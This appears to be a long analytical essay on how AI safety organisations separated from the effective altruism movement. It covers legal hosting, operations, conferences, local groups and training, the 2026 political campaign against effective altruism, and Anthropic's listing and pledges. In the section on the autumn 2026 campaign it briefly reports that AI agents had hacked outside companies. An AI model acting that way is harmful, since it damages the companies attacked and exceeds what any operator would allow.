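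CEA made the opposite choice. Its board had been open to other directions when it was looking for a new chief executive. *Stewardship* (Robinson and Howie, 2025) lists the options CEA rejected: closing, breaking up, renaming itself, or becoming an AI organisation. Robinson wanted CEA to remain devoted to principles that could apply to any cause, though he expected AI safety to keep receiving more attention than any other.

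CEA decided to repair the reputation of the name "effective altruism" rather than hide it. This reversed the working group's advice to avoid publicity. Robinson and Howie argue that effective altruists had let their critics define them, and that a better reputation would let members work elsewhere without having to "hide or disguise their ideas or associations". CEA's programmes grew in 2025, but this does not show whether AI safety would recruit more people under the effective altruism name or its own. In November 2026 Robinson told AFP that AI safety received the most emphasis but it would be "false to say EA is AI safety".

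Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. It had worked mostly for Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and now wanted to attract other donors. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) adds that people often confused it with better-known organisations, and that "open" no longer suited it because it had stopped its practice of publishing notes from nearly every conversation with experts. In the new name, "co" refers to collaboration and "efficient" to cost-effectiveness.

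None of these reasons concerns effective altruism or FTX. Coefficient Giving (2025) calls its plans to work with more donors a key reason for the change. Berger, now its chief executive, told an interviewer that the new name was not meant to solve a problem. An organisation trying to attract wealthy donors might prefer not to mention a reputational motive, but the stated reasons are enough to explain the change, and the old name did not mention effective altruism either.

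The restructuring that came with the new name may matter more for AI safety than the name itself. Coefficient Giving turned its programmes into separate funds, so a donor can now support work on AI without also supporting work on farm animals. It split its work on recruiting people to tackle catastrophic risks between a fund for AI and a fund for other global catastrophic risks, and the second also supports some effective altruism projects. Coefficient Giving says the team doing this recruiting work kept the same members and structure.

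AI safety and effective altruism have separated their names most clearly in university groups. Within a few years, the number of AI safety groups grew from almost none to about 70, according to *AI Safety University Organizing*, which collects the views of organisers at 13 of them. Many had started inside effective altruism groups. Open Philanthropy used to fund both kinds, but it passed the effective altruism groups to CEA and later most of the AI safety groups to Kairos, which specialises in AI safety field-building. It said that it preferred to hand over small grant programmes when it could, and that until Kairos there had been no clear candidate to take on the AI safety groups.

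Some of these groups do well without the effective altruism name. Khire, yix and colleagues, in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*, report that more than 15 members found AI safety roles in one academic year. They call it an outlier year and give no figures for an effective altruism group at the same university, so it is hard to say how much recruiting under the AI safety name helped.

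Organisers often belong to both the effective altruism and AI safety communities. Jason Chin came across both in the summer of 2025, then founded the Virginia AI Security Initiative at the University of Virginia and helped to revive the effective altruism group there. In August 2026, a University of Pennsylvania student trying to restart an AI safety group thanked people at EA conferences for encouraging the idea (*Help re-start AI safety at UPenn*). A first-year student can now join an AI safety group without hearing of effective altruism, even if its founder got the idea at an EA conference.

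## What do causes gain and lose by running their own institutions?

An AI safety group needs a bank account, an accountant and a way to train new members, even if it drops the effective altruism name. It can still share these with other causes, or it can pay for its own.

In *Downsides of Small Organizations in EA* (2023), Ozzie Gooen argued that the movement was split into too many organisations. A few funders supplied most of its money but spread it across many small organisations, a combination he thought unusual. Large organisations can move people to urgent work, while two small charities can share an employee only after awkward negotiations. Gooen wrote that Amazon built the first version of Prime in under two months largely because Jeff Bezos could quickly assign the right people to it.

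Large organisations can also close weak projects more easily, because they can give the staff other work. A small charity that closes its only project has to dismiss everybody, so its leaders tend to find reasons to carry on even when the project is no longer useful. If a funder turns them down after two to six months, they apply to another, and some charities continue for a long time with too little money to do much.

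Gooen did not accept that Effective Ventures (EV) had failed because it was too big. He guessed that it had about 100 employees, while the Gates Foundation had about 1,600 and the American Civil Liberties Union 1,155. The comparison is good evidence that charities don't have to be tiny, but those organisations have managers who can overrule any department. Until FTX collapsed, EV had only volunteer boards above a dozen largely self-governing projects.

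Some people who replied to Gooen thought small organisations did better work. One said founders work much harder when the organisation feels like their own. Another cited research finding that inventors hired by established firms earned 12.6% more than those hired by young firms but produced 6 to 11% less innovation. A third reader spent ten minutes searching a list of the movement's organisations for sensible mergers and found fewer than she had expected. Policy groups, for example, may benefit from keeping their distance from one another.

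In another forum discussion that year, the head of a large research organisation favoured bigger organisations but said their greatest drawback was shared legal risk. A commenter compared this to a religious movement with a dozen congregations in one corporation, where one rogue cleric could bankrupt them all. An AI safety organiser in the same discussion wanted projects to share administration but not bosses. That distinction is useful because the case for sharing is much stronger for some services than for others.

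### Legal hosting

Gooen spent months on tasks such as choosing accountants for his research group, QURI, before Rethink Priorities became its fiscal sponsor. Sponsors often charge 6 to 10% of a project's income and may charge extra for help with operations.

Sponsorship suits small projects best because the fee grows with income. Suppose a project could run its own legal entity for a fixed $80,000 a year, or pay a sponsor 8% of its income. The two options would cost the same at an income of $1 million. A project with an income of $300,000 would pay its sponsor $24,000 and save money by staying, while one with $5 million would pay $400,000, five times the cost of independence.

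Besides the fee, a sponsored project risks paying for another project's mistakes. One commenter thought FTX's bankruptcy would have threatened the movement least if every grantee had been small and properly incorporated. The estate would have gained little from suing each one, and each would have had few other assets to lose. But many of the Future Fund's grantees were individuals, who had neither a company to limit their liability nor a sponsor's lawyers to advise them.

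Leaving a sponsor can be complicated. 80,000 Hours (2025) says it set up two entities because the English regulator doesn't clearly regard some of its work as charitable, such as advising people who are considering jobs at companies. But donors get better tax treatment if they give to a charity. So a charity takes the donations and funds the clearly charitable work of a separate non-profit company, which is not a charity and can also do the other work.

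EV made separation easier by helping its projects set up their new structures, and Robinson promised to publish EV's improved policies where possible so that others could use them. The head of Giving What We Can said this support had given his organisation sound governance from its first day. GovAI, which left in November 2024, called 2025 its most productive research year yet. That is its own judgement, and its field was growing anyway, but leaving does not seem to have disrupted its research for long.

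### Operations staff

Suppose a small charity needs 2,000 hours of administrative work a year, split equally between legal compliance, finance, personnel and recruitment. It could hire one full-time generalist or buy 500 hours from a specialist in each area. The employee of a hosting programme who gave this example thought the specialists would do better work and might need 5 to 15% fewer hours. The estimate was speculative, and the employee's team sold such services.

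A charity can buy operational help, such as bookkeeping, without joining another organization's legal entity. The American bookkeeping company Jitasa, for instance, advertises that it has more than 300 staff and serves more than 1,500 small non-profits. Its clients do not become liable for one another's debts, which makes operations the easiest service to share safely. But they depend on the same supplier, so one serious error or data breach could affect many of them at once.

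Outside specialists do not always perform better than a movement's own people. Someone who wanted EV to hire more outsiders made a spreadsheet of its major problems, expecting it to show that outsiders had handled them better. They had done better in some cases and worse in about as many.

Buying services also can't give a small organisation spare staff. The manager of one such organisation argued in reply to Gooen that if ten organisations each receive a six-month grant for one researcher, an illness can halt a whole line of work. One organisation with the same money could employ five people for a year and reassign the work when somebody left. The manager added that larger employers can offer parental leave and steadier jobs, which helps them hire people who can't take on risky careers. Another commenter answered that funders could solve much of this by giving small organisations longer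 grants.

### Conferences

CEA's February 2024 Bay Area conference kept the usual EA Global name and organisers but covered only global catastrophic risks and work supporting efforts to reduce them. *Review of EA Global Bay Area 2024 (Global Catastrophic Risks)* (Lorenz, Burduk and Isobel P, 2024) reported that 820 people attended and 184 of them answered a survey.

| Average per respondent | Bay Area 2024 (catastrophic risks) | Bay Area 2023 (general) | All three 2023 conferences |
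|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of recommending it, out of 10 | 8.78 | 8.54 | 8.70 |
| New connections | 9.05 | 11.5 | 9.72 |
| New connections that might prove important | 4.15 | 4.8 | 4.09 |
| Meetings booked through the app | 6.73 | 5.26 | 5.24 |

Attendees met fewer new people than in 2023, but considered a slightly larger share of them useful to have met (46% compared with 42%). When asked to compare the themed event with a standard EA Global, 37% of respondents said it was more valuable, 34% about the same and 9% less valuable. The other 20% had never been to a standard EA Global.

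However, about 90% said they would probably have come to a general conference too. The theme pleased the people who came but attracted few new ones, although a couple of professionals with at least 15 years' experience said they came because of it. The survey could not count people in other causes who stayed away. A year later, Haupt (2025) reported in *EAGs are back to being a cause area buffet?* that members of a local group who worked on global health or animal welfare were still asking whether they should go to the next conference.

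The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) dropped the theme partly because most attendees would have come anyway, according to its *Update on EA Global costs and 2024 CEA events team*. That is a good reason to doubt that the theme increased attendance, but we can't infer much from it about whether the conference was more useful to those who attended. The themed event did slightly better on usefulness. CEA also didn't test an AI safety conference without the effective altruism name. One reader thought such a conference could attract far more people, and Lorenz replied that the team had looked into the idea but was unsure whether CEA should run it.

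The themed conference cost about $1,900 per attendee, compared with an average of about $1,600 for the 2024 EA Globals. The location probably explains much of the difference. Better bargaining affected costs more than the subject of the talks did. In London, CEA cut venue and catering spending from $1.7 million for about 1,500 people in 2023 to $800,000 for about 1,400 in 2024, or from roughly $1,130 to $570 per person.

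Bigger conferences can cost more per person. After ticket income, EA Global cost about $1,300 per attendee in 2024, while the smaller regional EAGx conferences cost about $580 and received slightly higher ratings. Few venues in big British and American cities can hold a thousand people, and those that can usually require customers to use the venue's expensive caterers. Universities often rent out space for 400 quite cheaply. These averages leave out some of the organisers' costs. EA Global's *How much do EAGs cost and why* (2023) estimated that salaries, software and offices would add about 25% to its direct costs.

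The savings from scale come mainly from the organising team. CEA's team hired a production specialist, learned how to negotiate with venues and began sending one set of recording equipment from one EAGx to the next. An AI safety organisation that started its own conference would have to build a similar team or hire an existing one, which is possible because the same organisers can run separate events. CEA, for example, already runs the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-style meeting for senior people in one field, which grew from 168 attendees in 2023 to 213 in 2024.

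### Local groups

A city group that covers every cause needs only one mailing list, one regular venue and one experienced organiser. Splitting it into three may leave each part with a volunteer who moves away after a year. The EA NYC organiser who had asked the 2023 working group to consult local groups also warned it that funders might dismantle organisations that had taken years to build, and replace them with untested ones, if they started new groups for each cause instead of paying established groups to do new work.

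The growth of AI safety groups has so far been less disruptive. Kairos, the non-profit that supports many of them, said at its launch that one of its first two programmes had recently separated from CEA's groups team. Some of that team's experience therefore moved to Kairos. CEA also kept its general groups programme, and in 2025 it revived Stanford's effective altruism group, among others. But a group that needs reviving has already lost some of its knowledge and contacts, so the organiser was right that these are easy to lose.

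Kairos (2026) reports that its Pathfinder programme for organisers has grown from 15 people a term to more than 100. New groups receive an initial $500, a mentor and help with a budget. If a student group has no legal entity of its own, the money goes through BERI, a non-profit that supports work on existential risk. BERI acts as the group's fiscal sponsor and gives organisers a card with a spending limit, according to Kairos's announcement of the programme. Student organisers therefore don't have to explain a grant on a tax return. The arrangement also puts dozens of student groups in one legal entity, though each handles too little money to cause much financial damage by overspending.

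Accidents and misconduct are a bigger danger, because a student event can lead to a claim far larger than its budget. One commenter on Gooen's post therefore opposed a proposal to make city organisers employees of CEA, and suggested putting them in separate organisations that hold very little money. The organisers could still share training and administration, but a claim arising from a local meeting would not reach the money CEA needs for its other work.

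### Career advice

A careers service that covers many causes can help people who have not yet chosen one. It needs only one website and one set of general advice on job applications, and an adviser can point a biologist to pandemic research or to alternative proteins. But if the service shifts its priorities towards one cause, all the others lose part of their recruitment at once. This happened to some extent when 80,000 Hours turned its new work towards AI in 2025.

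Competing services offer some protection against this. Probably Good also gives career advice but takes a different view of which causes matter. The reader who had looked for mergers cited the two as organisations that should stay apart, since they make different bets and people can choose between them. But they duplicate work, and someone who visits only one may never learn that the other exists.

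No published figures show how 80,000 Hours' narrower focus has affected the cost of its work. From 2022 to 2024, its staff grew by 53% and the hours people spent on its content grew by 30%. A reader of the 80,000 Hours review calculated that the cost per hour spent on its content had risen from $14.90 to $18. But 80,000 Hours was still part of EV and had not yet announced its new focus, so neither independence nor specialisation explains the rise. By September 2025, people had spent more than twice as many hours on its content that year as in all of 2024, mostly because of a new video programme.

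### Training courses

Splitting by subject has worked better for training than for any other service. An introduction to effective altruism that teaches people to compare causes cannot also teach them how to test a language model for deception. Specialised courses need their own teachers and reading lists anyway, so separating them duplicates less work than separating other services.

BlueDot Impact began in 2021 as reading groups in Cambridge. According to its *About us* page, 400 people took its first AI safety course in 2022, and it trained 900 people in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024. By 2026 it had trained more than 10,000 people in total, had 20 employees and had raised $71 million. EV was its legal host when it launched the first course, so a specialised programme can start without its own legal entity.

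BlueDot names employers that have hired its former students but doesn't say how many were hired. Kairos found around 80 people who had taken part in its programmes and now work full-time at organisations it considers part of AI safety. It searched for them with an AI agent and checked the results by hand. Kairos believes it deserves much of the credit for a large share of these hires, partly because many of the people had taken part in no other programme. But it has no comparison group, and some of them would have found such work without Kairos.

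Applications to Kairos's research training programme, SPAR, rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months. Many applicants said that recent events in AI had prompted their interest, so the rise is weak evidence that separate institutions recruit better. The rise does show that such institutions can handle rapid growth. Kairos had only three employees in January 2026 and 12 later that year.

Both organisations have started to share work between causes again, on a smaller scale. BlueDot teaches biosecurity alongside AI, and Kairos has taken over a workshop series that covers both. Kairos is also building a database of promising people because field-building organisations had no good way to pass on their names. Gooen's argument implies that a single large organisation would have had less need for one. Kairos also plans its own operations team and an incubator for new projects, and one reader worried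 that it was taking on too much at once.

A cause can have its own institution and still depend on a major funder. Kairos has its own staff and specialises in one field, but it received $50 million for two years from Coefficient Giving. If Coefficient Giving stopped funding it, more than 100 student organisers and several training programmes could lose support at the same time.

### Designs between sharing and separation

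After EV's settlement, one reader suggested a sponsor that did little except host projects. Such a sponsor would not have to defend leaders or represent a community, so it could turn away risky projects more easily. Journalists would also have less reason to connect one project with another. But the projects would still share a legal entity, so a small AI group might be liable for an unrelated charity's debts.

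Rethink Priorities is only partly neutral in this sense, because it does its own research on the movement's causes. *Fiscal sponsorship*, the EA Forum's index of posts on the subject, lists Rethink Priorities' September 2022 announcement of a hosting programme and a December 2024 call for projects to support in 2025. Demand for hosting therefore continued after EV decided to stop providing it.

A sponsor can also put its riskier projects in a subsidiary, a separate company that it owns. If it keeps the two properly apart, a claim against the subsidiary should not reach the sponsor's money. Careful accounting can protect donations too, since in many places creditors cannot easily take money that a donor has legally restricted to another purpose. Both methods need lawyers and steady attention, which small sponsors tend to lack.

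Alternatively, each cause could have its own legal entity and buy accounting, recruitment and event management from the same suppliers. This keeps most of the savings in operations and conferences without making the entities liable for each other. It suits organisations that can already afford their own boards. But it doesn't give them a manager who can move staff between projects, the advantage Gooen valued most.

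Oxfam is a confederation of 21 affiliates, each with its own board and chief executive, plus an international board and director. This structure can keep members' debts separate while they share a name and coordinate their work. But it is expensive to run, as EV found with only two charities, and does little to contain a scandal, as the legally separate local United Ways found in 1992.

More sharing can also concentrate power. Someone who replied to Gooen suggested combining small organisations under a society of 50 to 500 members, who would elect its board. People recently connected with the movement's main centres of power could not join. Nobody seems to have tried this, and the members would have to be willing to spend time on budgets.

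The table compares these designs with a single charity that hosts every cause under one name and relies on one main donor. Financial risk here means the chance that a cause loses income at the same time as other causes do.

| Layer and design | Legal risk | Financial risk | Reputational risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal hosting:** neutral fiscal sponsor | Remains, shared with the sponsor's other projects | Remains if the donor is the same | Reduced |
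| **Legal hosting:** subsidiaries of one parent | Reduced if they are kept properly apart | Remains | Remains |
| **Legal hosting:** confederation with one name | Mostly removed | Reduced if members raise their own money | Remains |
| **Legal hosting:** fully separate entities | Mostly removed | Remains if the donor is the same | Remains if they keep the name |
| **Operations staff:** separate entities with a common supplier | Mostly removed | Remains, with some added risk from the supplier | Little affected |
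| **Conferences:** themed event run by CEA | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| **Conferences:** a cause's own event, with hired organisers | Mostly removed | Reduced if it has its own sponsors | Reduced if it has its own name |
| **Local groups:** AI safety groups with a common sponsor | Moves from the general charity to the sponsor | Remains, since one funder pays for many groups | Reduced |
| **Local groups:** separate entities that hold little money | Reduced | Remains | Remains if they keep the name |
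| **Career advice:** competing independent services | Mostly removed | Reduced if their donors differ | Reduced |
| **Training courses:** independent specialised provider | Mostly removed | Remains if the donor is the same | Reduced |

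## Does a separate name protect AI safety while people and funders are shared?

Most of the AI organisations that critics have attacked for their ties to effective altruism, including Anthropic and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), have never used the movement's name. Critics found the ties by looking at funding, past jobs and marriages. A separate name may keep casual observers from connecting AI safety with effective altruism, but it offers much less protection against someone who wants to publicise the connection.

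### Attacks before the 2026 campaign

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was helping to pay for AI advisers in Washington. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which placed fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. The arrangement wasn't secret, and outside groups have long paid for fellows in Congress. Horizon's name didn't refer to effective altruism, but reporters found the connection by following the grants.

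A month later, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Two of the four directors who removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism. Altman returned within days, and both left the board. Ped30's *WSJ* (2023), a blog post on The Wall Street Journal's coverage that week, is headlined "Two strikes against 'effective altruism'". The first strike was presumably FTX. The movement did have a connection with OpenAI, since Open Philanthropy gave the company $30 million in 2017, according to Scribner's *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026). But a law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded that the directors had acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not because of concerns about product safety.

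By 2026 the movement had critics in both parties. A former Biden official told Politico that people on the left in Washington "think EAs are the devil", according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. On the right, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to win regulations that would suit it. He later called organisations linked to effective altruism a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted tougher AI rules and would weaken the United States against its competitors.

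Sacks was right that many AI safety organisations share funders. Shared funding can explain why a group has money to publish its warnings, but those warnings may be correct whoever pays for them. In May 2026, the New York Post claimed that the movement had "embedded" more than 80 journalists in mainstream newsrooms. *Cult-like Effective Altruism spreads message with 80 journalists* (2026), a blog's repost of the article, includes its charge that the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein had long-standing ties to the movement. Such ties likewise don't show that anyone dictated what a journalist wrote.

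Critics had also noticed that people were dropping the name. In July 2026, Pirate Wires' *misanthropic altruism* (2026) attacked effective altruists for treating a preference for one's own family as a defect. It also said that scandals, above all Bankman-Fried's, had led many of them to renounce the label.

### The campaign of autumn 2026

In September 2026, after AI agents had hacked outside companies, several of the most powerful people in AI called for slower development, including Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They do not belong to one movement, and directors with ties to effective altruism had tried to remove Altman from his job three years earlier.

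The Trump administration rejected a slowdown, which it thought would help China. On Monday 14 September Trump told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that fears of AI taking over were "a hoax". The same day The Free Press published *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, an essay by Shyam Sankar, an executive at the software company Palantir. Sankar (2026) called effective altruism "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse" and compared its followers to Lenin's revolutionary vanguard. His phrase "overlapping institutions and fortunes" is a hostile but recognisable description of what the movement's causes share.

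Early that week the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Forlini also quotes Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, accusing the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission. By Thursday Semafor had published *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026), which reported that the administration had cast effective altruists as the enemy.

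People outside the administration were extending the label too. The blogger Venkatesh Rao has friends in the rationalist community, which grew up around blogs and forums about clear thinking and has long worried about AI. In *EA Safety*, Rao (2026) renamed the whole community the "EA formation". Someone who stops calling themselves an effective altruist cannot prevent critics from applying the term to everyone they work with.

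A memo attacking the movement began to circulate inside the White House the following week. In October the criticism spread to the left-wing press. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, mocked the administration's attack but argued that rich people in Silicon Valley had embraced the movement because it justified their wealth. eNCA reported that by 9 November the New York Post had called effective altruism a "wacky cult" and the Daily Caller had called it "The AI Doomsday Cartel". On 6 December, after the midterm elections, the conservative site Townhall published Atwell's *The Inhumanity of Effective Altruism* (2026) and listed it under the topics of Sam Bankman-Fried, fraud and Anthropic.

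### How the memo used other causes against AI safety

Curi and Caputo (2026), who obtained a copy of the memo for Axios, report in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that it was written by a political adviser to Trump who does not work for the White House. The adviser intended it for Trump to read and wanted to present effective altruism as a fringe collective, out of touch with ordinary Americans, that had "built the AI-doom pipeline".

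Its best-known passage accuses the movement of putting foreigners before citizens, shrimp before families, hypothetical future people before the living, and possible machine minds before Americans. The first two accusations concern global health and animal welfare, the third concerns longtermism, and the fourth concerns whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally. None of them addresses whether advanced AI is dangerous. Someone could believe that American families come first and still want the government to test powerful AI systems, since those families would be at risk too.

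The memo also mentions abortion and veganism, without tying either directly to Amodei. It mentions Bankman-Fried too, although Curi and Caputo noted that the adviser did not link him to the other complaints. His crime was one item in a long list made up mostly of opinions that people had argued for in public.

Hostile publicity about unpopular views is a different danger from the one FTX revealed. In the earlier model of five causes with a shared name, scandals in the other four added 0.04 units a year to AI safety's expected damage. Suppose an opponent also runs a campaign once every four years that publicizes an unpopular view in each of those four causes, and each view does half as much damage as a scandal. If a fifth of the damage again spreads to AI safety, the campaigns add 0.10 units a year (0.25 × 4 × 0.5 × 0.2).

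These numbers are hypothetical, but they show how lawful, sincere opinions could harm AI safety more than other people's crimes. Audits and background checks wouldn't prevent that harm. A charity can refuse a dishonest donor, but an animal welfare group can't drop its concern for shrimp to help AI researchers in Washington without abandoning its work.

Whether the association helps AI safety can also depend on the audience. AI safety once gained respectability from sharing a name with charities that distribute bednets, but the same connection is a reason for suspicion to someone who thinks the government already spends too much on foreigners.

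The movement's makeup also makes effective altruists easy to caricature. Forlini cites a 2024 survey of the movement in which about 70% of members leaned left, 75% were white and 69% were male, with an average age of 32. An AI safety group that recruits from the same universities will probably have a similar makeup, whatever its name.

In discussing Anthropic, the memo relied on personal connections. It named Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, among the people who had built the movement's network, and called these ties "The Anthropic knot". Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, who used to help run Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. Changing a name could not have hidden these connections from a political researcher.

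The campaign does offer some evidence that a separate name is useful. If most people already equated AI safety with effective altruism, Trump's allies would not have needed to introduce them to effective altruism. The surveys described earlier found that only about 1% of American adults clearly knew what the movement was. Akshyae Singh, who trains people to make videos about AI safety, told Transformer that the usual response outside Silicon Valley and Washington was "Who are you guys?" The name "AI safety" may have kept that audience from associating the field with effective altruism until politicians deliberately linked the two.

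### Were Anthropic's leaders misleading people?

Anthropic's leaders had been distancing themselves from effective altruism well before the campaign. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined the company early and helps write the principles for its AI model Claude, said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei has told interviewers that he is not a member of the movement.

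Scribner, by contrast, cites a TIME article that found deep ties to effective altruism among Anthropic's early staff and funders, though he adds that neither of the Amodeis has identified as an effective altruist. The critic Émile Torres (2026) goes much further in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calling Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and counting Dario Amodei among the very first effective altruists.

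Some effective altruists also objected to the disavowals. One argued that denying a connection became more common after FTX failed, when people who had happily called themselves effective altruists began to say they were only "EA adjacent". Most of these people had not changed their beliefs, colleagues or work. Anyone who asks an executive about effective altruism probably already knows something about the executive's past, so an evasive answer persuades nobody and makes a harmless association look shameful.

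The same writer accepted that people may stop promoting a movement or discuss AI without mentioning it. The difficulty arises when someone asks them directly about their involvement. An executive could then leave a critic with little to expose by stating her ties. She might say that she had been involved for several years, still sympathised with the main ideas and considered her company's work separate, or that her husband was prominent in the movement while she only gave to effective charities.

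The people who gave the shorter answers have a good case. Effective altruism has no membership list, and people can sincerely leave it because they reject its ethics, dislike its culture or lose interest. They don't have to keep an old label for a reporter's convenience. Daniela Amodei's statement was about how she sees herself, and her husband's beliefs are not evidence against it. Short magazine quotations may also leave out part of an answer.

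"Adjacent" can also be an accurate description, as it seems to be for one person who replied to the criticism. They had first heard of effective altruism because of the FTX scandal, gave 5% of their income to effective charities, had never been to one of the movement's conferences and had serious doubts about utilitarianism.

However, most listeners want to know about influence, which a statement about identity doesn't describe. A senator deciding whether to trust an AI company's advice may want to know who funded the company, who its leaders consult and whether they share a programme with other groups. If the executive answers only that she doesn't use the term, and the senator's staff then find out about the marriage and the early funders, they will reasonably wonder what else she left out, even if her answer was true.

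Nearly a third of the effective altruists surveyed a year after FTX failed had dropped the name but kept the ideas, which also gives outsiders reason for doubt. When someone disavows effective altruism, outsiders can't easily tell whether that person has left it or only stopped using the name. In 1992, the local United Ways made their distance from headquarters easy to check by withholding dues. The nearest equivalent for an AI organisation would be to publish its past and present funders, its leaders' other posts and the dates they left those posts.

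Disavowals can also harm the people who stay. If the best-known members all leave, the public will associate the name with Bankman-Fried and the members who remain, which gives those members a stronger reason to leave too.

The people who remain in the movement can unintentionally revive its association with FTX. In 2026 Manifund, which raises money for projects in the movement, hired Caroline Ellison, the former head of Alameda, for its administrative staff. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) reports that the hire caused considerable uproar. It let critics bring up FTX again four years after it failed, though there are good arguments for hiring people who have been punished for a crime.

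### Did the attacks work?

A Politico poll taken during the campaign found that 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Forlini suggested that hostility to AI had grown since the administration began its attacks, which would mean the attacks had failed or even backfired.

The poll can't show that, because measuring a change would require asking the same question before and after the attacks. Even then, other events could explain the difference. The heads of the leading AI companies had just warned the public about their own products, and AI agents had hacked real companies. Without the campaign, the share of people who were worried might have been 70%, or only 55%.

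Researchers could get a clearer answer from an experiment. They could describe the same AI safety bill to two random groups of voters, telling one that AI safety experts support it and the other that effective altruists do. The difference between the groups would show how much the effective altruist label reduces support. A third group could be told that AI safety experts support the bill and that the experts' funders also support effective altruism. This would test whether a separate name still helps when voters know about the shared funders.

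Poll results also depend on what people are asked to compare. In a 2025 Seismic survey, existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group, according to Transformer. People may think that AI could destroy humanity and still care more about their jobs or their children. Politicians can therefore support AI safety laws for reasons that have little to do with effective altruism, so opponents of those laws gain less from the movement's unpopularity.

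Interest in regulating AI remained bipartisan during the campaign. Curi and Caputo described AI safety as a concern of both parties in the article that revealed the memo. Forlini reported a worry that the attacks would end this bipartisan interest, because a Republican who supported regulation might now look like an ally of a left-wing cult. Nobody has published evidence of legislators changing their positions for that reason, though such a change could take longer than two months to appear.

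Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), a post-election analysis in Transformer, judged that campaign groups supporting AI safety had done well, the AI industry's groups had done poorly, and strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Anthropic helped fund the pro-safety side, giving $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

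These results make it unlikely that the attacks ruined AI safety as a political cause. But the same analysis found that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Trump was also very unpopular, with a net approval of minus 26 according to *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (Singer, 2026). Voters who rejected his party were probably not thinking about effective altruism.

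Ties to the movement can also do harm when Democrats control Congress. A Democratic donor told Axios that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and that their claims about AI safety were "bullshit". The donor had invested in an AI company, which gave them a financial reason to oppose effective altruists, but people with that interest fund campaigns in both parties.

The campaign may have been aimed at Trump rather than at voters. If so, its success depends on what he and his staff do. Any bill that Congress passes will still need his signature unless both houses can override a veto. Months before the adviser wrote the memo, White House officials had advised against a meeting between Trump and Amodei because, as one of them told Axios, "Dario's a little too weird". The memo cannot have caused that advice, but it would have given officials more reasons to keep Amodei out.

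Curi and Caputo thought the attacks were a worrying prospect for investors, but two months later Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 range it had first proposed. Investors mostly care about revenue, so the sale is weak evidence about reputation.

The movement's leaders saw an opportunity, and Robinson told AFP that "people are curious to learn about us now". But the growth he cited had begun in 2025, and many attendees of October's conference in New York had probably decided to go before September. Conference attendance also reflects supporters' enthusiasm, which can rise when outsiders attack them.

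Singer, whose writings helped start the movement, cited The Economist for the claim that most people familiar with effective altruism support it. But people familiar with a small movement have often sought it out. The campaign introduced the name to many people who hadn't been looking for it, and their opinion will matter more over the next few years.

### When Anthropic becomes the liability

Critics used to say that effective altruism compromised AI companies, but some now say the reverse. Williams published his version of this complaint on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. Scharpf (2026) objected as the founder of a health organisation and, in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, reminded effective altruists that they had not invented cost-effective philanthropy.

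Jacobin criticized where Coefficient Giving's money goes. Of the roughly $840 million it granted in 2025, nearly $490 million (about 58%) went to long-term and existential risks, mostly AI safety, and about $150 million (about 18%) went to global health and development. Jacobin also doubted that AI safety could still count as a neglected problem when a company founded to pursue it was worth $1.5 trillion.

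These figures are hard to reconcile with Robinson's statement to AFP that global health had received "much more money than AI" for many years. He may have been counting money from GiveWell's many other donors and from earlier years, when AI safety was a smaller field. Coefficient Giving also increased its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion in July 2026. But in 2025 the movement's largest funder clearly favoured long-term risks, so Robinson's answer gave an incomplete picture of its current priorities.

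Anthropic's share listing could make the financial connection much larger. The table's figures come from *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), which draws on TechCrunch's estimates and the company's filings. The first three rows assume a share price of about $95.

| Source of money | Estimated value | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $80 billion | The company owns the fund and has set no timetable for grants |
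| Shares pledged by employees | $23 billion | Most holders cannot sell for up to 180 days after the listing |
| Anthropic's match for those pledges | $53 billion | The company gives one or three shares for each one pledged |
| Seven founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112 billion, at the $83 offer price | Revocable, and the founders cannot sell for up to a year |

The first three sources add up to about $156 billion, compared with the roughly $160 million the FTX Future Fund gave away. The total changes by about $1.65 billion for every dollar change in the share price. At the offer price, it would be roughly $136 billion. By 4 December the shares were about 45% above that price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). At that level, the same commitments would be worth nearly $200 billion.

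The value of the founders' pledge has been just as unstable. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued the pledge in October using the latest private share price. Four weeks later, the same pledge was worth about 40% more.

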